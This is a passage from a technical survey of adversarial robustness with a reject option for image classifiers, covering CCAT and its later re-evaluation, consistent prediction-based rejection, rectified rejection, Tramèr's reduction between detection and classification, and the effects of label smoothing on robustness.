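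Doubling the L∞ limit defeats CCAT on CIFAR-10. Its error is then barely lower than that of half-and-half adversarial training and higher than that of TRADES. Black-box attacks alone raised CCAT's error to about 87%. An attacker who can choose among all the unseen attacks raises it to 94.8%, compared with 99.2% for half-and-half adversarial training. Without the larger L∞ perturbations, CCAT's error against such an attacker is 77.6%, while adversarial training's is still 99.2%.

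On SVHN, by contrast, CCAT came out ahead against both seen and unseen attacks:

| Training | Clean | L∞ 0.03 (seen) | L∞ 0.06 | L2 | L1 | L0 | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.7 | 78.7 |
| Adversarial, half-and-half | 3.4 | 56.0 | 88.4 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 73.6 | 33.6 |
| Adversarial, full batch | 5.9 | 48.3 | 87.1 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 89.4 | 26.0 |
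| CCAT | 2.9 | 39.1 | 53.1 | 29.0 | 31.7 | 3.5 | 3.7 |

The 53.1% error at twice the training limit was the best evidence on colour images that low confidence extends beyond that limit. For all unseen attacks combined, CCAT's error was 61.1%, compared with 99.9% for adversarial training.

Stutz and colleagues also compared CCAT with two detectors that use the internal features of an ordinarily trained network. On SVHN, the better detector, Mahalanobis, had errors of 73.0% for the smaller L∞ limit and 78.1% for L2. They attacked the detectors only with the two versions of PGD, so the true errors may well be higher. These high errors support their view that a rejection rule needs training against an attacker who knows about it.

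Letting the network reject 5% of correctly classified clean images instead of 1% helps little against the attack used in training. CCAT's error on CIFAR-10 falls only from 68.4% to 66.0%, because most of the adversarial examples that the network accepts have confidence well above the threshold. The change helps more against L0 attacks, where error falls from 23.0% to 11.1%.

In another test, the attacker perturbs images of random noise to raise the network's confidence. CCAT rejected all of these images on all three datasets, whereas 72.5% got past the best adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 images with ordinary corruptions, such as blur and noise, CCAT's average error on the images it accepts is 8.5%, compared with 12.3% for normal training. Some of that advantage comes from CCAT rejecting every image with certain kinds of noise, which gives it an error of 0% on them.

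### Signs that the attacks were too weak

On SVHN, Stutz and colleagues also report the error each attack run caused on its own, counting every restart as a separate attack. Against half-and-half adversarial training, the best single run caused an error of 52.1%, and all runs together caused 56.0%. Against CCAT, the best run caused 23.6%, the next best 13.7%, and all runs together 39.1%.

CCAT is harder to attack, as they conclude, but the search for failures also appears unfinished. When different runs succeed on largely different images, each additional run is likely to find new failures, so the total of 39.1% depends on when the evaluators stopped. For adversarial training, the runs succeed on such similar sets of images that more runs would probably find few new failures.

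The supplement reports how CCAT's error on SVHN varied with the settings of the confidence-maximising attack:

| Start | Backtracking | Iterations | CCAT | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Yes | 40 | 4.0% | 38.4% |
| Zero | Yes | 200 | 5.0% | 46.2% |
| Zero | Yes | 1,000 | 22.8% | 49.9% |
| Zero | Yes | 2,000 | 23.3% | 50.1% |
| Random, one restart | Yes | 2,000 | 5.2% | 51.8% |
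| Zero | No | 300 | 2.6% | 38.1% |

An evaluator who stopped after 200 iterations would have reported an error of 5.0%, and one who used a single random start would have reported 5.2% even after 2,000. The levelling off between 1,000 and 2,000 iterations shows only that this search from this starting point had stopped finding new errors. All runs together found errors on a further 16% of the images.

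Such sensitivity is what one would expect from the nearly flat output that CCAT trains for, which gives an attack little gradient to follow.

On MNIST, the CCAT network's error depended heavily on the attack's objective. Standard PGD with a limit of 0.3 changed the network's label on 100% of the images, yet the error after rejection was only 0.2%, because the attack was not designed to raise the confidence. The black-box attacks changed the label on 82.4% of the images and produced an error of 0.3%, while PGD-Conf produced an error of 7.1%. Almost all the evidence of CCAT's weaknesses on MNIST therefore came from one of the seven attacks, and if that attack was poorly tuned, the other six would not have exposed the problem.

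### A stronger attack

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, attacked CCAT again as part of a study of the downsides of rejecting inputs. They trained new CCAT networks with the original settings, including ρ = 10. They set the threshold so that the network rejected 5% of correctly classified clean images for SVHN and CIFAR-10, and 1% for MNIST.

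Their measure is robustness with detection, which they take from a 2022 paper by Florian Tramèr. It is the share of test images that meet two conditions:

- the network accepts the clean image and classifies it correctly
- for every permitted perturbation, the network either gives the correct label or rejects the input

In the example with 100 images, 89 meet the first condition and 59 of these also meet the second, so robustness with detection is 59%. Subtracting the confidence-thresholded robust error from 100% gives 60.8%. The results differ mainly because Chen and colleagues count the rejection of a clean image as a failure, so the two measures stay close as long as the network rejects few clean images.

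They compared the confidence-maximising PGD of Stutz and colleagues with an attack of their own, using these settings on SVHN and CIFAR-10:

| | PGD with backtracking | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Probability of whichever wrong class currently leads | Log-probability of one chosen wrong class, repeated for all nine |
| Initial step size | 0.001 | 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001 in separate runs |
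| Starts | 10 random | 5 random, 1 at zero |
| Iterations per run | 1,000 | 200 |
| Gradient steps per image | 10,000 | 32,400 |

Each run is shorter, but there are 162 runs per image instead of 10. An image counts as a failure if any run produces a wrong answer that the network accepts.

The comparison changes all these settings at once, so it does not show which mattered most. The logarithm is unlikely to be the main reason, because the gradient of log p points in the same direction as the gradient of p. Choosing the target class in advance probably matters more. When the output is nearly uniform, the top wrong class is only slightly ahead of the others, and which class is on top may change between iterations. The original attack always increases the confidence of the current top wrong class, even if a different one would eventually have reached a high confidence. The new attack targets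 each class separately for a full run.

The step size probably matters too. With steps of 0.001, a pixel needs 30 iterations to move from its original value to the limit of 0.03, and backtracking can only make the steps smaller. Each failed step divides the size by 1.1, so 25 failures cut it to less than a tenth. Backtracking also discards every step that lowers the confidence, so the search cannot cross a dip to reach a higher peak beyond it, whereas a step of 0.01 can jump over the dip.

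In the following table, the first column of figures is 100% minus the robust error that Stutz and colleagues measured with all seven attacks, at the rejection rates that Chen and colleagues later used. The other columns show robustness with detection for the new networks. The L∞ limits for these networks on SVHN and CIFAR-10 were 8/255 and 16/255, slightly more than the original 0.03 and 0.06.

| Dataset and L∞ limit | Original test, seven attacks | Re-test, PGD with backtracking | Re-test, stronger attack |
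|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 (seen) | 92.6% | 88.5% | 83.2% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 88.1% | 85.3% | 75.5% |
| SVHN, 8/255 (seen) | 63.5% | 64.1% | 45.3% |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 57.8% | 62.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (seen) | 34.0% | 43.7% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 10.7% | 38.2% | 8.8% |

Most of the fall from 38.2% to 8.8% on CIFAR-10 was already evident in the original evaluation. The 38.2% figure comes from a single attack, and the seven original attacks together had already reduced robustness to about 10%. For the seen attack on CIFAR-10, the stronger attack lowers robustness by about six points compared with the original evaluation.

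On SVHN at the larger limit, robustness fell from about 60% to 9.1%, and to 5.5% with AutoAttack added. Most images had confident adversarial examples just outside the training ball that the seven attacks, even with restarts, had missed. This removes the best evidence on colour images that CCAT's low confidence extends to larger perturbations. On MNIST it mostly does extend, since raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers CCAT's robustness by less than eight points.

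Chen and colleagues ran the same kind of attack and AutoAttack on adversarially trained networks with a confidence threshold. They measured the following robustness with detection.

| Training | MNIST 0.3 | MNIST 0.4 | SVHN 8/255 | SVHN 16/255 | CIFAR-10 8/255 | CIFAR-10 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 91.6% | 0.0% | 46.1% | 11.8% | 50.0% | 10.5% |
| TRADES | 94.0% | 0.0% | 52.9% | 12.6% | 50.0% | 15.1% |
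| CCAT | 83.2% | 75.5% | 45.3% | 5.5% | 27.7% | 8.8% |

CCAT is clearly better only on MNIST at the larger limit, where the adversarially trained networks fail on every image. On CIFAR-10 it trails adversarial training by 22 points against the seen attack. Some of this gap may come from the training settings, because Chen and colleagues trained the adversarial network on CIFAR-10 with weight decay and a different learning-rate schedule but kept CCAT's original settings. But even the adversarially trained networks in the original paper, with robust errors of about 60% (an accuracy of about 40%), did better than CCAT's 27.7% accuracy.

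Chen and colleagues' CCAT networks do not seem to be poor copies, even though CCAT was only a baseline in a paper promoting another defence and they may have had little reason to train it well. Under PGD with backtracking, their SVHN network had a robustness of 64.1%, close to the 61.5% implied by the original network's error under a similar attack, and their CIFAR-10 network did better than the original. A successful attack is also easy to verify, whatever the attacker's motives, by passing the perturbed image through the network and reading off the label and confidence. Chen and colleagues trained each network only once and tested it once, on 1,000 images, but a drop of more than 50 points is far too large to be sampling error.

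Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had already pointed to a possible weakness in CCAT in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*. They argue that CCAT calibrates the probability of the true class during training but rejects inputs using the largest probability of any class, which may not be calibrated on misclassified inputs. This does not quite describe the training loss, because CCAT's target covers all classes, and a network that matches the uniform target gives no class a high probability. But the objection does apply to inputs that the training attack missed, where the loss does not limit the probability of a wrong class. The stronger attack evidently found many such inputs.

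### The claims about other norms

The only unseen attacks in the re-test are larger L∞ perturbations. Chen and colleagues did not repeat the tests with L2, L1 and L0 perturbations, adversarial frames or random noise, so the re-test does not directly contradict CCAT's most impressive results on CIFAR-10. But those results come from similar attacks, and the L2 figures cannot be right.

In the original tests by Stutz and colleagues, the L2 attacks missed adversarial examples that the L∞ attacks found on the same network and the same images. An L∞ perturbation of 0.03 on an image with 3,072 values has an L2 length of at most 0.03 × √3072 ≈ 1.66. The tests allowed L2 perturbations of length up to 2, four times the usual 0.5, so every seen L∞ perturbation was also a permitted L2 perturbation. The true L2 error must therefore be practically at least as high as the error for the seen L∞ attack. But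 the reported errors were 68.4% for L∞ and only 52.2% for L2 on CIFAR-10, and 39.1% and 29.0% on SVHN.

With this correction, CCAT's L2 error on CIFAR-10 is at least about 68%. That is still well below the 98.4% measured for adversarial training, but now only slightly below the 70.9% for TRADES. The re-test gives a tighter bound. L∞ perturbations of 8/255 also fit within the L2 limit of 2, so the networks that Chen and colleagues trained can have an L2 robustness of at most 27.7% on CIFAR-10 and 45.3% on SVHN.

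A similar check on MNIST reveals a problem with the L1 attacks. The L0 attacks can change at most 15 pixels, which alters the image by at most 15 in the L1 norm, within the L1 limit of 18. CCAT's error should therefore be at least as high for L1 as for L0, but Stutz and colleagues report 1.8% for L1 and 14.8% for L0. The figures for TRADES and MSD have the same inconsistency, so the fault probably lies with the L1 attack in general, not with CCAT. Stutz and colleagues found step sizes much harder to tune for L1 and L0, and noticed that PGD in the L0 norm easily got stuck.

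CCAT's errors on CIFAR-10 were 58.8% for L1 attacks and 23.0% for L0 attacks, and no such argument sets a useful lower limit on either. These figures may be roughly right, but an attack that targets each wrong class separately, with several step sizes, could raise them considerably.

The re-test supports CCAT's accuracy on clean images, which does not depend on the strength of any attack. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues found that CCAT rejected 9.1% of clean images and classified 93.2% of the rest correctly, while adversarial training with a confidence threshold rejected 13.0% and classified 90.6% of the rest correctly. It is less certain that CCAT matches normal training on clean images. Stutz and colleagues report a clean error after rejection of 6.7% in their main results but 8.7% in the supplement for the same ρ, and normal training's 7.4% lies between the two.

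## Rejecting inputs: what it costs and how hard it is

Robustness with detection, the measure used in the re-test of CCAT, counts every rejected perturbation as a success. A defence can therefore score well by classifying clean images and rejecting nearly everything else. If a network accepted the clean test images but rejected any image an attacker had altered by even one brightness step, its score would equal its clean accuracy at every ε.

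Such a network would be easy to disable. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and needs a human to step in. They argue that rejections should be penalized when the perturbation is small, because the network could have classified the image correctly.

### How small a perturbation CCAT rejects

CCAT's training target makes this behaviour likely. With ten classes, the target for the true class is 0.1 + 0.9λ. It falls below a confidence threshold of 0.6, roughly the one for SVHN, when λ falls below 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.556. With ρ = 10, λ = (1 − r)^10, where r is the size of the perturbation as a fraction of ε. The target therefore reaches the threshold at

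r = 1 − 0.556^(1/10) ≈ 0.057

A network that fits its targets exactly would thus reject adversarial perturbations larger than about 6% of ε. For ε = 0.03, that limit is 0.0017, less than half a brightness step. On MNIST, where ε is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.85, the same calculation gives 1.8% of ε, or about 0.005.

CCAT networks do behave this way. Chen and colleagues found that CCAT rejects some perturbation no larger than 0.02, about five brightness steps, for 99.30% of the MNIST test points. By contrast, an adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold accepted and correctly classified at least 91% of these digits under every attack up to 0.06.

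### Putting a price on rejection

To measure this cost, Chen and colleagues introduce a rejection loss ℓ(r), a number between 0 and 1 that never increases with the size r of the perturbation. They use two forms:

- the step loss is 1 for perturbations up to α₀ε and 0 for larger ones
- the ramp loss is (1 − r/ε)^t, so with t = 2 a rejection costs 0.81 at a tenth of ε, 0.25 at half of ε and nothing at ε

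An accepted wrong answer has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of ℓ(r), and a correct answer has a loss of 0. The total robust loss is the average, over all test images, of the highest loss that the attacker can cause within the limit ε.

This number depends on the chosen rejection loss, and a developer may not know in advance how costly rejections will be. Chen and colleagues therefore also define a robustness curve. For each α between 0 and 1, it gives the share of images that meet two conditions:

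- the network accepts and correctly classifies every perturbation up to αε
- it either rejects or correctly classifies every perturbation up to ε

The curve's height is robustness with detection at α = 0 and ordinary robust accuracy at α = 1. Evaluators can use the curve to compute the total robust loss for any rejection loss. For the step loss, this total is 1 minus the curve's height at α₀. For the ramp loss with t = 1, it is the area above the curve.

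The table shows the total robust loss with the step loss for CCAT and for adversarial training with a confidence threshold.

| Training | Dataset and L∞ limit | α₀ = 0 | α₀ = 0.01 | α₀ = 0.05 | α₀ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | MNIST, 0.3 | 0.168 | 0.172 | 0.926 | 1.000 |
| CCAT | MNIST, 0.4 | 0.245 | 0.252 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| CCAT | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.723 | 0.729 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Adversarial | MNIST, 0.3 | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
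| Adversarial | MNIST, 0.4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Adversarial | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.501 |

On MNIST, CCAT's loss barely changes when rejecting inputs perturbed by up to 0.004 counts as a failure, but it is above 0.9 when that threshold is raised to 0.015. The calculated value of 0.005 lies between the two thresholds, so the training target seems to explain the jump. CCAT's one clear advantage in the re-test, on MNIST with a perturbation limit of 0.4, almost disappears if rejecting an input perturbed by up to 0.02 is counted as an error.

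How bad it is to reject an input depends on the application. If a person reviews all rejected images anyway and attacks are rare, α₀ = 0 may be a fair choice. CCAT is a poor fit for a system that has to keep running while someone tampers with its inputs.

### Rejecting inputs near the decision boundary

Is there a classifier that rejects large perturbations but still answers on small ones? Chen and colleagues show that one can build it from any ordinary classifier f* that is reasonably robust. Their construction rejects every input within a distance δε of the decision boundary, meaning that some point within that distance has a different label. Elsewhere it returns the label that f* gives. Their Theorem 1 bounds its error at each point of the robustness curve:

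error at α ≤ robust error of f* at the limit max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}

The two terms correspond to the two things an attacker might want.

- **A rejection of a small perturbation.** The attacker can move the image by αε and needs to end up within δε of the boundary. This works only if the image starts within (α + δ)ε of the boundary.
- **An accepted wrong answer.** The attacker has to cross the boundary and go at least δε beyond it, otherwise the classifier rejects the input. Going back towards the original image by δε leads to a point that f* still misclassifies, at a distance of at most (1 − δ)ε from the image.

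If ε is 8/255 and δ is 1/4, the classifier rejects everything within 2/255 of the boundary. An attacker can then get a wrong answer accepted only for images within 6/255 of the boundary. An attacker who can change an image by at most 4/255 (α = 1/2) can cause a rejection only within that same distance. For α up to 1/2, the error is therefore no higher than the robust error of f* at 6/255. Without rejection, it would be the robust error at 8/255. At α = 1, the bound is the robust error at 10/255, which is worse than having no reject option.

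A wider margin δ thus protects better against accepted errors but makes it easier to force rejections. Chen and colleagues prove that the bound is tight, meaning that for each α there are simple data distributions on which no selective classifier does better. They state the theorem for two classes, but the same argument works for more. A network's gain depends on how many images lie between (1 − δ)ε and ε from its decision boundary.

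### Consistent prediction-based rejection

Finding the exact distance to a deep network's decision boundary is infeasible, so Chen and colleagues approximate it with PGD. Their method, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), runs on each input at test time. It needs an adversarially trained network but no additional training.

1. Run the network on x and note the predicted class.
2. Starting from x, take m steps of PGD that lower the probability of that class, staying within a small consistency radius of x.
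3. Run the network on the end point. If the class has changed, reject x, otherwise return the class from step 1.

The consistency radius is the largest that keeps the rejection rate for correctly classified clean images near a chosen level. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN that level is 5%, which gives a radius of 0.0055, or 1.4/255, with 10 PGD steps. For MNIST it is 1%, with a radius of 0.1 and 20 steps. Each decision on a CIFAR-10 image therefore takes 10 forward and backward passes, plus two forward passes.

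To get a wrong prediction accepted, an attacker has to fool the network at both the perturbed image and the end point of step 2. The end point has no simple gradient, so Chen and colleagues treat it as equal to the starting point when they compute gradients, but compute it exactly when they evaluate a perturbation. They try each wrong class separately. They also search for small perturbations that cause CPR to reject the image.

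| Method on CIFAR-10 | Robustness with detection, 8/255 | Same, 16/255 | Total robust loss (ramp, t = 2), 8/255 | Same, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence threshold | 50.0% | 10.5% | 0.507 | 0.895 |
| TRADES, confidence threshold | 50.0% | 15.1% | 0.503 | 0.849 |
| CCAT | 27.7% | 8.8% | 0.984 | 0.998 |
| Adversarial training, CPR | 56.7% | 17.1% | 0.443 | 0.836 |
| TRADES, CPR | 57.1% | 21.9% | 0.438 | 0.787 |

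Chen and colleagues report that CPR lowers the total robust loss on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3% for perturbations up to 16/255. This is a relative reduction, from 0.849 to 0.787. At 8/255 the reduction is at least 12.8%. Their supplement also includes the ramp loss with t = 1, which penalizes rejecting large perturbations more heavily. With that loss, the reduction at 16/255 is only 5.8%.

The gain in robustness is about what one would expect from the theorem. With a consistency radius of 1.4/255, the network has to withstand perturbations of about 6.6/255 instead of 8/255. Without rejection, the adversarially trained network is right on 84.8% of clean images and on 47.6% of images under attack at 8/255. Linear interpolation between these values gives about 54% at 6.6/255, close to the 56.7% measured with CPR. The remaining gap could be a real advantage, or the attacks may have missed a few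 adversarial examples. AutoAttack alone would have put robustness at 60.7%, so the adapted attacks lowered the estimate by four percentage points.

Rejecting inputs does more harm on MNIST, where an adversarially trained network can classify even heavily perturbed digits correctly. At a perturbation limit of 0.3 and with the ramp loss for t = 2, CPR's best loss is 0.130, compared with 0.075 for TRADES with a confidence threshold. In the supplement, CPR also does worse than TRADES for t = 1 and t = 3. TRADES without rejection correctly classifies 89.3% of the digits under attack at this limit. Once CPR is added, an attacker can force a rejection or an error on 99.6% of them. CPR mostly protects against wrong answers and does little to stop an attacker who only wants to force rejections.

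### Rectified rejection

CPR changes the test an input must pass but leaves the network unchanged. Pang and colleagues instead train the network to estimate its own mistakes. They start from the probability the network assigns to the correct class, which they call the true confidence. If a network is given an image of a cat and outputs 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for cat and 0.1 for all other classes, its confidence is 0.7 but its true confidence is 0.2.

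True confidence would be an excellent basis for rejection, but it can't be computed at test time because the correct class is unknown. Pang and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD, and the model classified 53.6% of the images correctly. When they rejected images using a threshold on ordinary confidence, set to reject at most 5% of the correct answers, accuracy on the accepted images was 57.2%. The same kind of threshold on true confidence gave 88.8%.

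Pang and colleagues therefore train a small additional network, A, to estimate it. A shares most of its layers with the classifier and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying this number by the confidence c gives the rectified confidence, c · A. During adversarial training, an extra loss term pulls the rectified confidence towards the true confidence, which can be computed because the training images have labels. The ideal value of A is the true confidence divided by c, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29 for the cat above.

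They prove that confidence and rectified confidence together can separate right answers from wrong ones. Take an error level ξ between 0 and 1, and suppose that A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value and that c is greater than 1/(2 − ξ). The argument then takes two lines:

- If the answer is right, the ideal value is 1, so the rectified confidence is at least c(1 − ξ/2), which is greater than 1/2.
- If the answer is wrong, the true confidence is at most 1 − c, so the rectified confidence is at most 1 − c + cξ/2, which is less than 1/2.

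For example, with ξ = 0.5, A may be off by up to 0.25 and the confidence has to exceed 0.67. Among answers that meet these conditions, rejecting those with a rectified confidence below 1/2 removes every wrong one and keeps every right one.

The weak point is the condition on A. Checking it requires the true label, so a user cannot tell whether the guarantee applies to a given input. An attacker can also choose a perturbation that makes A inaccurate. When an answer is confident but wrong, an accurate A is already enough to detect the mistake, so the theorem assumes much of what a defence has to achieve. In Pang and colleagues' own tests, only about half of the adversarial inputs met the conditions.

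The measured gains are small. Under PGD with 100 steps at 8/255, accuracy on accepted images rose from 57.3% to 58.2% for adversarial training, from 57.6% to 58.5% for TRADES and from 51.7% to 53.9% for CCAT. These attacks targeted only the label. An attack that tried each wrong class separately reduced the accuracy of CCAT with ordinary confidence to 34.2%, while adversarial training with rectified rejection lost only two points. CCAT's drop was an early sign that choosing the target class in advance matters when attacking it.

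Pang and colleagues also designed five adaptive attacks that combined the classification loss with the rectified confidence, each with 500 steps and ten restarts. They report that rectified rejection still did better than the baselines. In another test, they searched for the smallest L2 perturbation that fools both the classifier and the rejector. On CIFAR-10, it was 3.28 for rectified rejection and 2.70 and 2.42 for two other rejectors. But an attack counted as successful only if the rejection score exceeded the median score of the training set. A real system would accept many inputs below that median, so an attacker would often need a smaller perturbation.

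Chen and colleagues later attacked rectified rejection by raising the product of A and the probability of each wrong class in turn. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, rectified rejection had a robustness with detection of 48.8%, compared with 50.0% for adversarial training with a plain confidence threshold. On MNIST and SVHN, it was behind by about a percentage point or less at the seen limits. With 1,000 test images, these differences are too small to show that rectified rejection is worse, but there is no sign of its reported advantage.

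### Turning a detector into a classifier

These modest gains suggest that detecting adversarial examples may not be much easier than classifying them. Tramèr (2021) proved a version of this in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Given a detector that is robust up to a distance ε, he constructs a classifier without a reject option that is equally robust up to ε/2. For an input x̂, the classifier does the following.

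1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that input. If there is none, guess.

Suppose x̂ is a perturbed version of a clean image x, at most ε/2 away, and the detector is robust on x. The search in step 2 will find an input that the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and is within ε/2 of x̂. If the search finds some other input x′ first, x′ is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x. A robust detector either rejects such an input or labels it correctly, and it has accepted x′, so the label is correct.

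The proof works for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, and the classifier is at least as accurate on clean images as the detector. Tramèr compares the result to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct about half as many.

Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023), in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, use error-correcting codes directly, because they too object that rejection methods refuse weakly perturbed images. Each class has a binary codeword, and a separate network predicts each bit. With 16 networks and codewords that differ in at least 8 bits, the system can correct up to 3 wrong bits and reject the input if more are wrong. Correction makes the system less selective. With ten classes, a random 16-bit string has a 0.015% chance of matching a codeword exactly, but about an 11% chance of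 being within 3 bits of one. A single perturbation may also fool more than three networks at once, which is too many to correct. Fentham and colleagues recommend the method over CCAT only where some wrong answers are acceptable.

Tramèr also proves the converse. A classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust up to ε by rejecting every input within ε/2 of a point that the classifier labels differently. This is the construction in Chen and colleagues' theorem with δ = 1/2 and α = 0, and CPR is an approximation of it that takes little compute and uses a smaller radius. The exact detector may reject every clean image on which the classifier is not robust, so its clean accuracy can be as low as the classifier's robust accuracy.

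Neither construction is practical, since each requires an exhaustive search of a ball in a space with thousands of dimensions. Tramèr argues that this should not make the result much less surprising. The constructed classifier needs no more training data than the detector and uses the extra computation only at test time, and nobody knows how to turn such computation into much higher robustness. The main limit on robust classifiers also seems to be data, since adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. He acknowledges that this is evidence about current methods, not a proof.

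### How surprising is a detection claim?

The reduction gives a quick test for new defences, which is whether an ordinary classifier could plausibly achieve the claimed robustness at half the perturbation limit. For example, a detector with 90% robustness at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies a classifier with 90% robustness at 4/255. At the time, the best classifier trained without extra data had about 79% robustness at 4/255.

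Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the claimed results implied a classifier far better than any known. One CIFAR-10 detector from 2019 was claimed to reach at least 75% for L2 perturbations up to 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at 1.45. An MNIST detector was claimed to reach 74% at an L2 limit larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. Most of the 14 detectors had not been tested against adaptive attacks, and stronger attacks later broke a number of them. Proven results fit the reduction closely. The best certified detector reached 37% at 8/255, and the best certified classifier reached 39% at half that size, 4/255.

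CPR passes this test easily, because its 57.1% at 8/255 would require a classifier with 57.1% at 4/255, and much better ones exist. But a claim can pass and still be false. CCAT's original evaluation on SVHN implied a classifier with about 58% at half the larger limit, only six points above what TRADES achieved there, yet stronger attacks removed most of CCAT's reported robustness.

In recent work on rejection, Sournac and colleagues train selective classifiers that output a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, keep an ordinary classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and then trains on images perturbed to make the classifier predict a chosen wrong class and to lower the verifier's probability for the correct one. At test time,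 the system rejects an input if the verifier gives too little probability to the classifier's answer, using thresholds that reject about 5% of clean images.

When Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked the classifier and verifier together on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, about 57% of the perturbations that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier. The figure was nearly the same for PGD, which was used to train the verifier, and for two attacks that were not. An ordinary classifier has almost no robustness, so robustness with detection was at most about 40%. That is below the 50% that Chen and colleagues measured for adversarial training with a confidence threshold, though on a different network. The claim is believable by Tramèr's test.

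The method also uses patterns of internal activations to make the training attacks harder, but these patterns mainly help clean accuracy. Most of the protection comes from training the verifier to recover the correct class on attacked images, which is adversarial training of a second classifier. As is usual with adversarial training, the verifier is less accurate on clean images, at 85.7% compared with 93.0% for the unchanged classifier.

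On CIFAR-10, 96% of the successful attacks with L2 perturbations up to 3.0 also bypassed the verifier. This limit is six times the usual one, and the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had only 30% robust accuracy at about half of it, so no current detector could be expected to do well there. Like most adversarially trained networks, the verifier was also trained with only L∞ perturbations.

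## Softened labels and selection of uncertain examples

CCAT softens the labels of perturbed images only. A simpler approach softens the label of every training image by the same amount, which requires no attack during training and adds almost no computation. Most of the apparent robustness of this approach came from gradient masking, although early tests suggested that it could match adversarial training.

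### Two losses that favour less certain outputs

Label smoothing mixes the correct label with the uniform distribution. With K classes and a smoothing factor α, the target is 1 − α + α/K for the true class and α/K for each of the others. For ten classes and α = 0.1, these targets are 0.91 and 0.01.

The effect is easiest to see in the logits, which are the class scores before the softmax function. If one logit is larger than another by m, the first class has exp(m) times the probability of the second. A network therefore fits the smoothed target exactly when the true class leads every other class by

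m = ln(0.91/0.01) ≈ 4.5

With ordinary one-hot labels, which are 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the gap between the true class's logit and the others grows. Raising the gap from 4.5 to 10 lowers the loss from 0.095 to 0.0004. With smoothed labels, the same change raises the loss from 0.50 to 0.90, so training moves the gap back to 4.5.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, measured the range of the logits in trained networks. It is close to the calculated gap:

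| Smoothing factor α | Target for true class | Target for each other class | Best gap | Measured range of logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no limit | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Entropy maximisation keeps the one-hot label and subtracts the entropy H of the output p from the loss:

L = cross-entropy − λ H(p)

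For ten classes and λ = 2, this loss is lowest when the true class has a probability of about 0.33, with a logit 1.5 above the others. Label smoothing has the same optimum at α = 0.74. Both losses therefore train the model to be only about a third confident, even on a clear photograph of a cat. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2020) compared the two losses at these settings in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning*.

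With label smoothing, the loss grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero. The entropy term changes the loss by at most λ ln K, or 4.6 in this example, so the network can give almost no probability to a few classes if it spreads its probability over the rest.

Neither loss trains the network to be less certain on attacked images than on clean ones, which a rejection rule would need.

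### Smaller gaps and smaller gradients

A smaller gap between logits sounds like a disadvantage, since an attacker has less to overcome. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, explain why it might still help. If the logits change linearly with the input, the smallest L∞ perturbation that makes class k overtake the true class y is

ε = (z(y) − z(k)) / ‖∇z(y) − ∇z(k)‖₁

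The numerator is the logit gap. The denominator, called the gradient gap, measures how fast an attacker can close it. With a logit gap of 10 and a gradient gap of 1,000, the attacker needs a perturbation of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness steps. Dividing every logit by ten leaves this distance unchanged, because both gaps shrink by the same factor. Smoothing therefore adds robustness only if the gradient gap shrinks by a larger factor than the logit gap.

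Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training reduces both gaps, but the gradient gap much more. They hoped to get the same effect with less computation by reducing the logit gap directly.

*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) similarly argues that smoothing protects a network by reducing the gradient gap. The gradient gap is only the denominator, and smoothing also reduces the numerator.

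On MNIST, the two effects cancelled out. Shafahi and colleagues trained networks with smoothing factors of 0.2, 0.75 and 0.95, and all three had 0% accuracy under PGD with 40 steps and a perturbation limit of 0.3. When they combined smoothing with Gaussian noise on the training images, accuracy rose to 79%, compared with about 11% for noise alone and 93% for adversarial training.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the combination seemed to do better than adversarial training. One smoothed network had 53.9% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for the adversarially trained network. But the smoothed network's accuracy fell to 40.7% when the attack maximised the margin (the largest wrong logit minus the true one) instead of the cross-entropy. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under that attack was 46.9%.

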